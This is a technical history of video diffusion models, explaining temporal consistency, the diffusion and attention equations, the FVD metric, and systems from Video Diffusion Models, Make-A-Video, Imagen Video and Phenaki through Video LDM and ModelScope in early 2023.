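# How quickly AI video became temporally consistent: video diffusion models from 2022 to 2026

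## What temporal consistency is and why video is hard to generate

Temporal consistency means that the objects, people, lighting and background in a video stay the same from frame to frame, or change only in ways that make sense. Filmed footage has it automatically because the camera records a scene that persists between frames. A neural network computes every pixel of a generated video without such a scene, so it relies on what it learned in training to keep details like the color of a coat the same.

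Most text-to-video systems are diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image or a clip is left. In April 2022 these models made tiny 16-frame clips. By late 2026 commercial systems were making 15 to 30 seconds of high-resolution video with sound. Diffusion models produced good single images first, and much of the work since then has gone into keeping a long sequence of frames consistent.

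### Four kinds of consistency

A video can come apart in several ways, and a model that avoids one of them may still fail at the next.

Flicker is the easiest kind of temporal inconsistency to see. Each frame looks fine when the clip is paused, but during playback the brightness jumps or the texture of a wall crawls. *A Survey* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists flickering light, flickering object colour and unstable textures among the usual symptoms.

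Stable identity means that a thing stays the same throughout a clip. *TokenFlow* (Geyer, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2023) describes a clip from Gen-1, an early video model by Runway, in which the beak of an origami stork changes colour. With another method, a wolf's nose changed colour when the wolf turned its head. Such changes can be slow and smooth, so a thing can lose its identity without any flicker in the clip.

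Persistence means that objects stay consistent while they are temporarily out of view. A man who walks behind a pillar should come out on the other side in the same jacket. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2026 test of video models, starts a process such as scissors cutting a rope, then blocks the view, switches off the light or turns the camera away. Among other things, it checks whether objects have vanished, reappeared, teleported or changed appearance. Keeping a hidden object consistent is harder than keeping a visible one consistent, because the frames in between contain no pixels of the hidden object to copy.

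Physical plausibility can fail when the other three hold. On the launch page for its video model *Sora 2*, OpenAI gives the example of a clip from an older model in which a basketball player misses a shot and the ball teleports to the hoop. OpenAI was promoting a product, but the older models included its own first Sora.

These categories overlap (the teleporting ball breaks persistence too), and papers define them differently. Yin and colleagues count stable identity as "spatial" consistency, meaning that any two frames are compatible with each other, and use "temporal" only for the transitions between frames. They formalize temporal consistency as a model that learns $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, C)$, the probability of the next piece of video given all earlier pieces and the instructions $C$. Under these definitions, a clip can be spatially consistent across every pair of frames and still have jumpy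 motion.

### How a diffusion model works

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling a real picture. Call the picture $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the picture's weight in the mixture is about 0.28 at step 500 and below 0.01 at step 1,000, where almost everything left is noise. The same equation applies to video, with $x_0$ as a whole clip.

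The network then receives the spoiled picture and the step number, and has to estimate the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over pictures, noise draws and steps:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ its parameters. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture, since either can be calculated from the other and $x_t$ using the mixing equation. The loss is simpler than the one derived from probability theory, which weights the steps unequally. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got better pictures. They attributed the improvement to training that put less emphasis on the nearly clean images and more on the difficult, noisy ones.

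Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise $x_{1000}$, asks the network what the noise in it looks like, removes a small part of that, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

In this formula $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of $\bar\alpha_t$, $z$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its amount, which is zero on the last step. A network that minimises squared error returns the average of all the clean pictures that could lie under the noise. Pure noise could hide any picture, so removing it in one step would give a grey smear. Small steps let the rough layout settle before the details. They also require running the same large network repeatedly, between 25 and 1,000 times per picture in the systems whose computation Rombach, Blattmann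 and colleagues (2021) set out to reduce in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

The denoising network in these early systems is a U-Net. It shrinks the image to a coarse grid through layers of convolution (small filters that look at neighbouring pixels), then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. At the coarse levels it also uses attention, the operation on which most later work on consistency depends. Each position in the image computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares its query with the keys of all positions, and takes in a blend of their values, weighted by how well query and key match:

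$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The letter $d$ is the length of the lists. Whereas convolution connects neighbours, attention can connect distant points in one operation, such as the left and right edges of a picture or, if the designers allow it, frame 1 and frame 100.

Text enters by the same route. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, a language network turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and the image positions send their queries to the words instead of to each other. On its own this often follows the prompt only loosely, and most systems therefore add a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in text-to-video systems) at random, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with the condition $c$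 and without it. During generation they compute both estimates and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

At $w=0$ this is the plain model. Raising $w$ makes each picture better and the set of pictures less varied.

Rombach and colleagues' main contribution was to run diffusion on compressed pictures instead of pixels. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks made up of an encoder, which compresses a picture, and a decoder, which restores it. The compressed form is called the latent space. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512×512 picture becomes a 64×64 grid. Diffusion runs on this grid, and the decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass.

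### Why good frames do not add up to a video

Even an excellent image model produces inconsistent video if it generates each frame from separate noise. *Text2Video-Zero* (2023) describes the resulting frames as random images that share only the meaning of the prompt. If the prompt is a panda on a beach, both the panda and the beach change with every frame, or 24 times a second in a typical video.

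Editing an existing video is an easier test of consistency because the original footage supplies the layout and motion. Geyer and colleagues applied an image-editing model to each frame separately and got beautiful frames that "lack any temporal consistency". To measure the inconsistency, they used software to estimate how each pixel moved in the original video, shifted an edited frame by that motion and compared the result with another edited frame. The difference, called the warping error, was 11.3 (in thousandths) for separate editing and 3.0 for their own method, which edits a few frames jointly and spreads the result to the rest. Passing the unedited video through the autoencoder gave an error of 2.0, so 3.0 is close to the best any method could do with that decoder. Viewers preferred the joint method to separate editing in 94% of comparisons.

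The viewer comparisons were useful because warping error can be misleading. A rival method that directly minimised this error reached 1.8, yet viewers preferred the TokenFlow clips in 71% of comparisons. The rival's clips changed over longer stretches of time, which the warping error did not capture.

Part of the difficulty is the noise from which a diffusion model starts. In *Preserve Your Own Correlation*, Ge, Nah and colleagues (2023) ran an image model backwards on real video frames to recover the noise from which it would have generated each one. The noise maps of frames from the same video had an average cosine similarity of 0.206, compared with 0.001 for frames from different videos (1 means identical direction, 0 no relation). Independent noise for every frame is therefore a poor starting point when an image model is used to make video. Identical noise for every frame doesn't work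 either, because it produces a frozen clip. Since a frozen clip is perfectly consistent, a consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing how much moved.

The training loss can also miss flicker. Suppose a network renders one patch of wall two units too bright in every frame, and another alternately two units too bright and two units too dark. A loss that scores each frame separately is the same for both patches, though only the second flickers. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026), a paper on video compression, makes this point about its own training objective and considers adding a term that compares the change between neighbouring frames in the output with the corresponding change in the source. If $e_t$ is the error in frame $t$, the real motion cancels, leaving $e_{t-1} - e_t$, which is zero for the first patch and four units in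 size for the second.

The autoencoder can also cause flicker, even when the diffusion network does not. *Align your Latents* (2023) reports that an autoencoder trained only on still images introduced flicker when it processed a coherent sequence. The paper fixed this by adding layers to the decoder that work across time and training them on video.

### The size of a clip

The obvious answer is to generate all the frames together, so that each can draw on the others. That runs into arithmetic. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 frames. At 1280×720, each frame has 921,600 pixels with three colour values apiece, and the clip comes to

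$$120 \times 1280 \times 720 \times 3 = 331{,}776{,}000$$

values. A 512×512 picture has 786,432, so the clip is some 420 times larger. It is also about 1,700 times larger than a clip of 16 frames at 64×64, the size at which the early models worked.

Attention adds to the problem because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions. Compressing each frame by a factor of 8 along both sides still leaves 14,400 positions per frame, or 1.7 million for the clip. Full spacetime attention compares every position with every other, which takes about 3 trillion comparisons in each attention layer at each denoising step. Factorised attention needs about 25 billion, because it compares each position with those in its own frame and then, separately, with the same spot in the other frames. This makes consistency harder to maintain, since a moving object does not stay on the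 same spot. Real systems compress the video further, which is possible because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and much of the clip's 332 million values is repetition.

Video data are also scarcer than image data. Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA trained on about 1.2 billion captioned images but only 22.5 million captioned videos. A video model has to learn motion as well as everything an image model learns, and it has far fewer videos than images to learn from.

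### Two ways of keeping score

Research papers mostly report the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced. They feed a set of real clips and a set of generated clips through a network that had learned to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, and record its outputs. For each set they take the mean of those outputs, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which captures how the outputs vary together. The distance between the real set $R$ and the generated set $G$ is

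$$\text{FVD} = \lvert\mu_R - \mu_G\rvert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. The first term grows when generated clips differ from real ones on average, the second when they vary too little or in the wrong ways. Unterthiner and colleagues checked the measure by damaging real videos, and it responded both to blurred frames and to frames in the wrong order. Two samples of real clips from one collection still score above zero, and the score depends on how many clips go in, so figures are comparable only at equal sample sizes. FVD also has a bias towards the content of frames, the subject of *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024).

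An arena score comes from people who see two clips made from the same prompt by unnamed models and pick the better one. The Elo formula from chess turns these choices into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time against it.

### Six thresholds and three dates

"AI can now make a minute of video" can refer to any of three milestones. A capability is first shown when its developer publishes a paper or clips it has selected. It is publicly usable when an ordinary person can sign up and get such clips from their own prompts. It is available with open weights when anyone can download the parameters of a model that reaches the same level and, with enough hardware, run it at home. The gaps between these milestones can be wide. In November 2024, Melnik, Ljubljanac and colleagues still judged open models not comparable with commercial ones in quality, resolution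 or duration (*Video Diffusion Models*).

Six thresholds, each with its own three dates, cover the distance from the first clips to a film.

1. A coherent low-resolution clip of a second or two. Melnik and colleagues list the first video diffusion model, from April 2022, at up to 64 frames of 128×128 pixels, and that settles when it was first shown. Any public service or download of that modest standard counts for the other two dates.

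2. About five seconds in high definition, meaning roughly 1280×720 or more. Google's Imagen Video showed 128 frames at 1280×768 in October 2022, a little over five seconds at 24 frames a second. A paper does not move the public date or the open one.

3. About a minute. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) announced "a minute of high fidelity video" from the first Sora on 15 February 2024. For public use the service itself has to return a minute, whatever the underlying model can do in the laboratory. Open weights count even if the minute takes all night to compute.

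4. A clip hard to tell from filmed footage. Length and pixels do not settle this one; it takes viewers who do not know which clip is which. A first showing is weak evidence here because of the hand-picked clips. Public access lets outsiders choose the prompts, and open weights let them repeat the test on a model that nobody has changed in the meantime.

5. Several shots with the same characters. A cut removes the neighbouring frame that a model could otherwise continue from, so identity has to survive without it. Creative Bloq's *What is Sora 2?* describes a model that follows instructions across several shots while keeping the state of its world, and Notebookcheck (2025) dates the start of its release, in the United States and Canada, to 30 September 2025. That gives a latest possible date for public use, since another service may have got there earlier. For open weights, the downloadable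 model has to keep the characters without a person repairing them between shots.

6. A feature film from one prompt. Ninety minutes is 1,080 clips of five seconds, and the characters, the places and the plot have to hold across all of them. A director who generates thousands of clips and cuts the best ones together has made a film with AI but has not crossed this threshold. Software that plans, generates and joins the shots by itself would cross it. A finished film made that way would fix the first date, a service that returns one to any customer the second, and the third would require the planning software to be downloadable along with the video model.

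## The first video diffusion models, April to October 2022

Before diffusion, the best generated video came from two other kinds of model. One kind, the generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that makes clips and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Clark, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Adversarial Video Generation on Complex Datasets*, trained a GAN called DVD-GAN on about 500,000 YouTube clips of human actions. It made clips of up to 48 frames, or four seconds, at 128×128 pixels. The textures were good, but objects became less coherent at higher resolutions. Castrejon, Ballas and Courville (2022), in *Cascaded Video Generation for Videos In-the-Wild*, also saw inconsistencies over time and suspected that the discriminator covered fewer than 10 frames at once. Such a discriminator would miss an error that Clark and colleagues give as an example,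 in which an object leaves the picture and returns much later in another colour. The other kind, the autoregressive model, turns video into tokens, which are small blocks of compressed picture, and predicts them in sequence, as a language model predicts words. *CogVideo* (Hong, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a month after the first video diffusion paper, generates a few keyframes this way and then fills in the frames between them. It compresses each frame as a separate image, which Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Phenaki*, blame for poor motion.

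### A U-Net for 16 frames

In April 2022, *Video Diffusion Models* (Ho, Salimans and colleagues) applied diffusion to video and changed very little in the method used for images. It kept the mixing equation, the squared-error loss and the stepwise generation, but replaced the single image with a block of 16 frames at 64×64 pixels. Most of the new work was in the denoising network, a "3D U-Net" that *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, calls the paper's core innovation.

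An image U-Net uses filters that cover 3×3 pixels. In the 3D version, they cover 1×3×3 (one frame by 3×3 pixels), so each filter still works on one frame at a time. The existing attention blocks also stay within a frame. After each of these, Ho, Salimans and colleagues added a temporal attention block, in which every position attends to the same position in the other 15 frames. Frames exchange information only through these temporal blocks.

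This method, called factorised attention, saves a lot of computation even on tiny clips. The network uses attention on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions. On the largest grid, 16 frames have 16,384 positions, so full spacetime attention would make about 268 million comparisons. Factorised attention makes about 17 million, of which only 262,144 are between frames.

Each temporal block compares only matching positions, but the network can follow a moving object because temporal and spatial blocks alternate. A temporal block brings information from another frame, and the next spatial block spreads it across the picture. The coarse grids also help, because an object that moves by a few pixels often stays in the same cell. On the 8×8 grid, each cell covers 8×8 pixels of the original frame.

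### Training on images and video together

The temporal blocks are easy to switch off. If each frame can attend only to itself, the network becomes an ordinary image model that processes several pictures at once. Ho, Salimans and colleagues used this to train on both videos and still images. They added unrelated stills to the end of each 16-frame clip and blocked temporal attention between each still and every other frame.

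They tested the effect with a small text-to-video model and 10 million captioned videos. The model's FVD was 202 without extra images, 68 with four images per clip, and 58 with eight. The individual frames also improved. Their average FID, the still-image counterpart of FVD, fell from 37.5 to 15.6.

The paper gives a statistical explanation for why stills, which contain no motion, improved the video score so much. Frames from one clip are nearly identical, so a training batch of 128 clips contains 2,048 frames but only 128 different scenes. Adding eight stills per clip brings in 1,024 more scenes while increasing the number of frames by only half. Each update to the network then uses a more varied sample, though this also introduces some bias away from the video objective. The comparison was slightly uneven, because every version trained for 200,000 steps and the one with eight stills therefore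 processed 50% more frames. That difference is unlikely to explain a fall of more than two-thirds in FVD.

The stills in this experiment came from the same video collection. Villegas and colleagues instead used images from elsewhere to train Phenaki, a model that does not use diffusion. When they replaced half of the video in its training data with captioned images, its motion got worse, with FVD rising from 169 to 240, but its still pictures got much better. The model also learned things that were missing from the training videos, such as pencil drawings.

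Text guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, involved a similar trade-off. In the large model of Ho, Salimans and colleagues, raising the guidance weight from 1 to 5 improved the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can easily recognise the frames and when they vary from clip to clip. But it also raised FVD from 42 to 164, indicating that the clips became less like real video.

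### From 16 frames to 64

At ordinary frame rates, 16 frames last less than a second. A longer clip has to continue from frames already generated, and Ho, Salimans and colleagues wanted to do this without training a separate model. They first tried an existing approach they call the replacement method. The program denoises old and new frames together, and at every step it overwrites the old frames with their finished versions plus the right amount of noise for that step. This was meant to make the new frames fit the old ones, but they often didn't, even when they looked good on their own.

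The new frames, $x^b$, can fail to match the finished old frames, $x^a$, because of what the network estimates. At each step it estimates the average of all the clean $x^b$ that are consistent with the noisy clip, but the correct estimate would average only those that also fit the finished $x^a$. Early on, noise hides most of $x^a$, so the two averages can differ greatly, and the new frames start to form a different scene.

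Their solution, reconstruction guidance, uses the fact that the network estimates the old frames as well. The program compares that estimate, $\hat{x}^a$, with the true $x^a$ and adjusts the new frames to reduce the difference:

$$\tilde{x}^b = \hat{x}^b - \frac{w_r\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{2}\,\nabla_{x_t^b}\,\lVert x^a - \hat{x}^a\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^b$ is the usual estimate of the new frames, $x_t^b$ is their noisy version, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the weight of the clean clip in the mixture, and $w_r$ sets the strength of the correction. The gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The correction works because temporal attention connects the frames. If the noisy new frames suggest a different scene, the estimate of the old frames becomes less accurate, and the gradient gives the change to the new frames that would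 improve it.

In a test that extended 16-frame clips to 64 frames, FVD was 136 with reconstruction guidance and 451 with the replacement method. The first frames scored almost the same either way, so the difference came from the continuation. With the replacement method, successive blocks of frames looked like unrelated clips made from the same prompt.

The same formula can also add frames between existing ones or increase the resolution. For the largest samples in the paper, one model generated 16 frames at 64×64, spaced four frames apart. A second model, which handled nine frames at a time, turned them into 64 frames at 128×128, or 2.7 seconds of video at 24 frames a second.

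Diffusion models also beat older kinds of models on standard tests of video prediction, in which a model receives the opening frames of a real clip and generates the rest. On Kinetics-600, the dataset used to train DVD-GAN, models had to generate eleven frames from five. The diffusion model reached an FVD of 16.2, against 25.4 for the best earlier model in the comparison and 69.1 for a version of DVD-GAN. On a set of about 44,000 videos of a robot arm pushing objects, it scored 66.9 against 86.9. Unlike most of its competitors, the diffusion model had not been trained specifically for prediction, and it used reconstruction guidance to take account of the opening frames.

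### Motion without captions

*Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, Meta, September 2022) described a system that could be trained without captioned video, which was scarce. The system learned what things look like, and which words describe them, from 2.3 billion captioned images. It learned how things move from about 20 million videos, without using any captions.

The two halves are connected by CLIP, a network that turns both pictures and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its caption. The first model in the chain takes the prompt and produces the list that a matching picture would have. It trains only on captioned images. The second, a diffusion model, turns such a list into frames. Because its input is a picture's list instead of text, it can train on any footage, captioned or not.

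Singer and colleagues started with an image diffusion model and added a small convolution over time after each image convolution, and a temporal attention layer after each spatial attention layer. April's 3D U-Net had connected the frames only through attention. The new layers initially passed their input through unchanged, which preserved what the network had learned about images. Before training on video, the network therefore generated 16 different images that each matched the prompt but were inconsistent with one another. The new layers learned to make them consistent by training on video clips at 1 to 30 frames per second, starting with the higher rates, at which little changes between frames.

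A generated clip starts as 16 frames of 64×64 pixels. An interpolation model adds four frames in each of the 15 gaps between them, for a total of 76. Two more models enlarge the frames, first to 256×256 and then to 768×768.

Enlarging a frame requires inventing detail, and the video flickers if that detail differs from frame to frame. The first enlarging model therefore processes frames together, which Singer and colleagues found worked much better than enlarging each frame separately. They lacked the memory and the high-resolution video to do the same for the second model, so it enlarges frames one by one, starting from the same noise each time. The shared noise encourages the model to invent the same detail in every frame. The clip still moves because the smaller frames already contain the motion.

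For their main comparison, Singer and colleagues collected 300 prompts and fixed the list before generating any videos. Human raters preferred the quality of Make-A-Video to that of CogVideo in 73% to 77% of cases, depending on the language of the prompts. They also preferred it in 84% of comparisons with the 28 clips on the website for *Video Diffusion Models*, which may have shown that model at its best. The raters judged overall quality, not consistency alone, and the clips from April also had a lower resolution. On UCF-101, a set of short action clips, Make-A-Video had an FVD of 367 without training on that set, while CogVideo had 702 at best. Singer and colleagues doubted this test because the network behind FVD expects 16 frames, or about half a second, so a coat that changes colour over four seconds would hardly affect the score.

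Because Make-A-Video was trained without video captions, it could not learn to match words to things that only a video can show, such as whether a person is waving from left to right or from right to left.

### One clip through seven models

Google's *Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed on 5 October 2022 and went back to training on captioned video. It used 14 million captioned clips, 60 million in-house captioned images, and a public set of 400 million more captioned images. The system is a cascade, in which the first model makes a small, coarse clip and the others add frames and resolution. The design came from image generation, where Ho, Saharia and colleagues (2021) had used it to reach high resolutions in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation*.

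One of the samples on Google Research's *Imagen Video* project page has the prompt "Sprouts in the shape of text 'Imagen' coming out of a fairytale book." A language network turns this sentence into vectors, which go to all seven diffusion models. The clip then grows as follows:

| Stage | What the model does | Frames | Width × height | Frames per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generates the first clip | 16 | 40×24 | 3 | 5.6 billion |
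| 2 | Adds frames | 32 | 40×24 | 6 | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | Adds resolution | 32 | 80×48 | 6 | 1.4 billion |
| 4 | Adds resolution | 32 | 320×192 | 6 | 1.2 billion |
| 5 | Adds frames | 64 | 320×192 | 12 | 780 million |
| 6 | Adds frames | 128 | 320×192 | 24 | 630 million |
| 7 | Adds resolution | 128 | 1280×768 | 24 | 340 million |

The first clip of the book and its sprouts is about the size of an icon, but it already lasts 5.3 seconds, as long as the finished video. Stage 2 adds frames between the existing ones, stage 3 doubles the width and height, and stage 4 quadruples them. Stages 5 and 6 each double the number of frames, which brings the clip to 24 frames a second, and stage 7 quadruples the width and height again. The finished video has about 126 million pixels across all its frames, 8,192 times as many as the first clip's 15,360, but the model that made the first clip has almost half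 of the cascade's parameters.

The cascade keeps a clip consistent because its first model determines what happens over the full 5.3 seconds, at a size small enough to make attention between all frames practical. The later models use convolutions over time, which connect only nearby frames. Ho, Chan and colleagues also tried temporal attention in these models and saw no significant improvement, probably because the incoming clip is already consistent across frames. The last model has no attention and trains on small crops of the picture.

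The drawback is that the later models build on whatever the first one produces. Castrejon and colleagues had built a similar cascade out of GANs, and when its clips were inconsistent over time, the cause was often a poor clip from the first level.

Smaller errors can also cause problems for later models in the chain. Each enlarging model is trained on real videos that have been shrunk, but during generation it receives another model's flawed output. Ho, Chan and colleagues therefore added random amounts of noise to the small videos during training and gave the model the noise level as an input. They also added a little noise during generation, which hides flaws but leaves the structure visible. This technique also comes from work on images, where Ho, Saharia and colleagues found it crucial to quality. It makes each model less sensitive to the exact output of the one before, so all seven can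 be trained at the same time.

Another change dealt with flicker in colour. Diffusion models had usually estimated the noise $\epsilon$. To get from there to the clean clip, the program divides by the clip's weight in the mixture, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. At the noisiest steps that weight is below 0.01, so an error in the estimate grows more than a hundredfold. Imagen Video's networks estimate a combination of noise and clip instead:

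$$v = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$$

The clean clip is then $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,v$, which requires no division. Ho, Chan and colleagues compared estimating the noise with estimating $v$ on the step from 80×48 to 320×192. With noise estimates, the colour of the whole picture shifted from frame to frame. Estimating $v$ avoided these shifts, and the network also learned faster.

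The seven models together took 618 seconds to generate one batch of clips. Ho, Chan and colleagues then trained new versions to imitate the originals in 8 steps each instead of 128 or 256, which cut the time to 35 seconds with little change in the scores. They also trained the first model at three sizes, with 500 million, 1.6 billion and 5.6 billion parameters. FVD improved with each increase, and they concluded that still larger models would do better.

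According to Melnik and colleagues, the cascade largely disappeared once systems ran diffusion in a compressed latent space, which reduced the computation needed for high resolution.

### Two minutes at low resolution

Imagen Video and Make-A-Video both produced clips no longer than about five seconds. In the same weeks, a team mostly from Google showed Phenaki. The Decoder reported in October 2022 that the Phenaki demo ran for about two minutes and followed a short script.

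Phenaki's encoder compresses 11 frames of 128×128 pixels, or 1.4 seconds at 8 frames a second, into 1,536 tokens. Except in the first frame, each token covers 8×8 pixels over two frames, so the encoder compresses time as well as space. Villegas and colleagues encoded and decoded real videos with this encoder and with others that treat every frame separately. The decoded videos had an FVD of 66 with Phenaki's encoder and 167 with the best of the others, even though Phenaki's used fewer tokens. The others reproduced single frames slightly better.

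To generate a clip, Phenaki starts with all tokens blank. A transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, predicts all of them at once. Phenaki keeps some of the predictions, blanks the rest and repeats the process 12 to 48 times. Like a diffusion model, it refines the whole clip in rounds, but it fills in missing tokens instead of removing noise.

The model extends a video by encoding its last few frames, typically five, and having the transformer generate what follows, from either the same prompt or a new one. This can repeat indefinitely because the encoder never uses later frames to compress earlier ones. With five old frames in an 11-frame block, each round adds six new ones, so a two-minute video would take about 160 rounds.

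In each round, the transformer receives only the prompt and the last 0.6 seconds of video. If a character leaves the picture for longer than that, the model has no record of what the character looked like.

The long clips also contained little detail. At 128×128 pixels and 8 frames a second, two minutes of video have about 16 million pixels, an eighth of the number in a 5.3-second Imagen Video clip. On the Kinetics-600 prediction test, Phenaki had an FVD of 36.4, more than twice the April diffusion model's 16.2. *A Survey of AI Text-to-Image and AI Text-to-Video Generators* (2023) describes Phenaki as limited to simple actions and lacking fine detail.

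Judged by length alone, Phenaki reached the third threshold, about a minute of video, in 2022 rather than 2024. Ho, Chan and colleagues mention a diffusion model that had already made videos of up to 25 minutes, though only of a restricted range of scenes. Neither model was shown to produce a detailed minute of video from any prompt, which is what OpenAI announced with Sora.

### What failed, and who could use the models

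The published samples still showed several of the old failures. Imagen Video could rotate an object, such as a Victorian house or an origami elephant, while roughly preserving its structure, but Ho, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the shape was not exactly consistent. This is a failure of identity, even though the object never leaves the picture.

Phenaki's best-known sample begins with a teddy bear swimming in the sea. The first three prompts describe the bear, the fourth describes a panda, and the bear gradually turns into one. Villegas and colleagues present this as a success because the video stays smooth while following the new prompt. The transition has no flicker, but it is physically impossible, and a filmmaker would have cut to another shot. Make-A-Video left longer videos with multiple scenes and events to future work.

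The automatic scores barely reflect such failures. Ho, Chan and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well individual frames matched the prompt, and Imagen Video's clips scored 25.2 where real videos scored 24.3. The generated clips scored higher even though objects in them still bent out of shape, because guidance pushes each frame towards the prompt and the measure ignores whether the frames are consistent with each other.

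Outsiders could not check these results with their own prompts. Ho, Salimans and colleagues withheld their models in April because of possible misuse, including fake content and harassment. Meta published a paper and samples for Make-A-Video but offered no public access at launch. Google Research withheld the model and code for Imagen Video, citing social biases and stereotypes that its filters could not reliably catch. The Phenaki team released neither a model nor a demo.

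That left CogVideo, which Singer and colleagues described in September 2022 as the only public model that made video from any text prompt. Its weights were free to download, and *FETV* (2023), a later benchmark, reports that the model needed about 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, as much as the largest consumer cards of the time had. Open weights for the first threshold, a coherent low-resolution clip, therefore arrived within months of its first demonstration, but the model was autoregressive.

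## Image models extended to video, 2023

In 2023, several groups built video models from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that was free to download and used the latent design of Rombach and colleagues. Its network had already learned what a raccoon looks like, but the groups still had to make it draw the same raccoon in many consecutive frames. Make-A-Video had extended an image model in a similar way in 2022, but it worked on pixels, which takes more computation, and reproducing it would have required a great deal of hardware.

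### Temporal layers in a frozen image model

In April 2023, researchers at NVIDIA and several universities described Video LDM (latent diffusion model) in *Align your Latents*. The model keeps the layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which process each frame of a clip as a separate image, and adds temporal layers between them. Before each temporal layer, the model regroups the frames' features into a sequence so that the layer can compare frames, and afterwards it separates them again.

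Each temporal layer turns its input $z$ into an output $z'$, and the network passes on a mixture of the two:

$$z_{\text{next}} = \alpha z + (1-\alpha)\,z'$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and each temporal layer learns its own. If every $\alpha$ is 1, the temporal layers have no effect and the network is an image model again. Training adjusts only the temporal layers and these weights, about 656 million parameters, while the 865 million in the original image layers stay frozen. Video training therefore can't overwrite what the network learned from images. In a test on driving footage, frames from a small Video LDM had an FID of 48.3, only slightly worse than the 47.0 for its image model alone.

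Stable Diffusion had been trained on 512×512-pixel images and would have produced poor ones at 512×320, the size of the training videos. The researchers therefore briefly trained its original layers on single video frames before freezing them. The frames came from WebVid, a public set of 10.7 million captioned stock clips. They look worse than Stable Diffusion's original training images, and this step lowered image quality slightly. The model could still animate styles missing from WebVid's realistic footage. One published sample shows the Orient Express as a moving oil painting.

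### From eight key frames to 113 frames

Video LDM first generates key frames about half a second apart. An interpolation model then adds three frames to each gap, and runs again to fill the new gaps the same way. Eight key frames become 29 frames and then 113, enough for 4.7 seconds at 24 frames a second. A decoder turns the compressed frames into pixels, and a final diffusion model enlarges them from 512×320 to 2048×1280.

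Any of these steps can bring flicker back, so the researchers added temporal layers to all of them. They trained the decoder against a discriminator that evaluates several frames at once, so it can penalise details that jump between frames. They did not change the encoder, because a new one would have produced compressed pictures that the frozen layers had never learned to denoise.

The researchers tested several parts of the design on driving videos, with these FVD scores (lower is better):

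| Part of the design | FVD without it | FVD with it |
|---|---|---|
| Image training before video training | 1,155 | 534 |
| Convolution over time in addition to attention | 704 | 534 |
| Video training for the decoder | 391 | 33 |
| Video training for the enlarging model | 166 | 45 |

The scores for image training and convolution come from generated clips. The other two come from real clips that the autoencoder reconstructed or the last model enlarged, so those scores are much lower. The enlarging test gives the clearest evidence about consistency. Single frames were about equally good with and without video training (an FID of 19.9 against 19.7), so the difference in FVD comes from how well the frames fit together.

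On UCF-101, a dataset of action clips, Video LDM had an FVD of 551, better than CogVideo but worse than Make-A-Video, which was trained on more video. *Align your Latents* warns that FVD rewards short-term smoothness more than realism. On mountain-bike footage, an older GAN had a slightly better FVD than Video LDM, but raters preferred Video LDM by 54% to 42%.

### What the public could make in March 2023

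By then the public already had a model of this kind. *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an Alibaba system as the first open-source text-to-video diffusion model. Like Video LDM, it adds temporal convolution and attention layers to Stable Diffusion, but Alibaba's team trained the original layers along with the new ones. To keep the network from forgetting what it had learned from images, the team used an eighth of its processors to train on captioned images, treating each as a one-frame video. ModelScope kept the still-image autoencoder unchanged, which left a source of flicker that Video LDM reduced.

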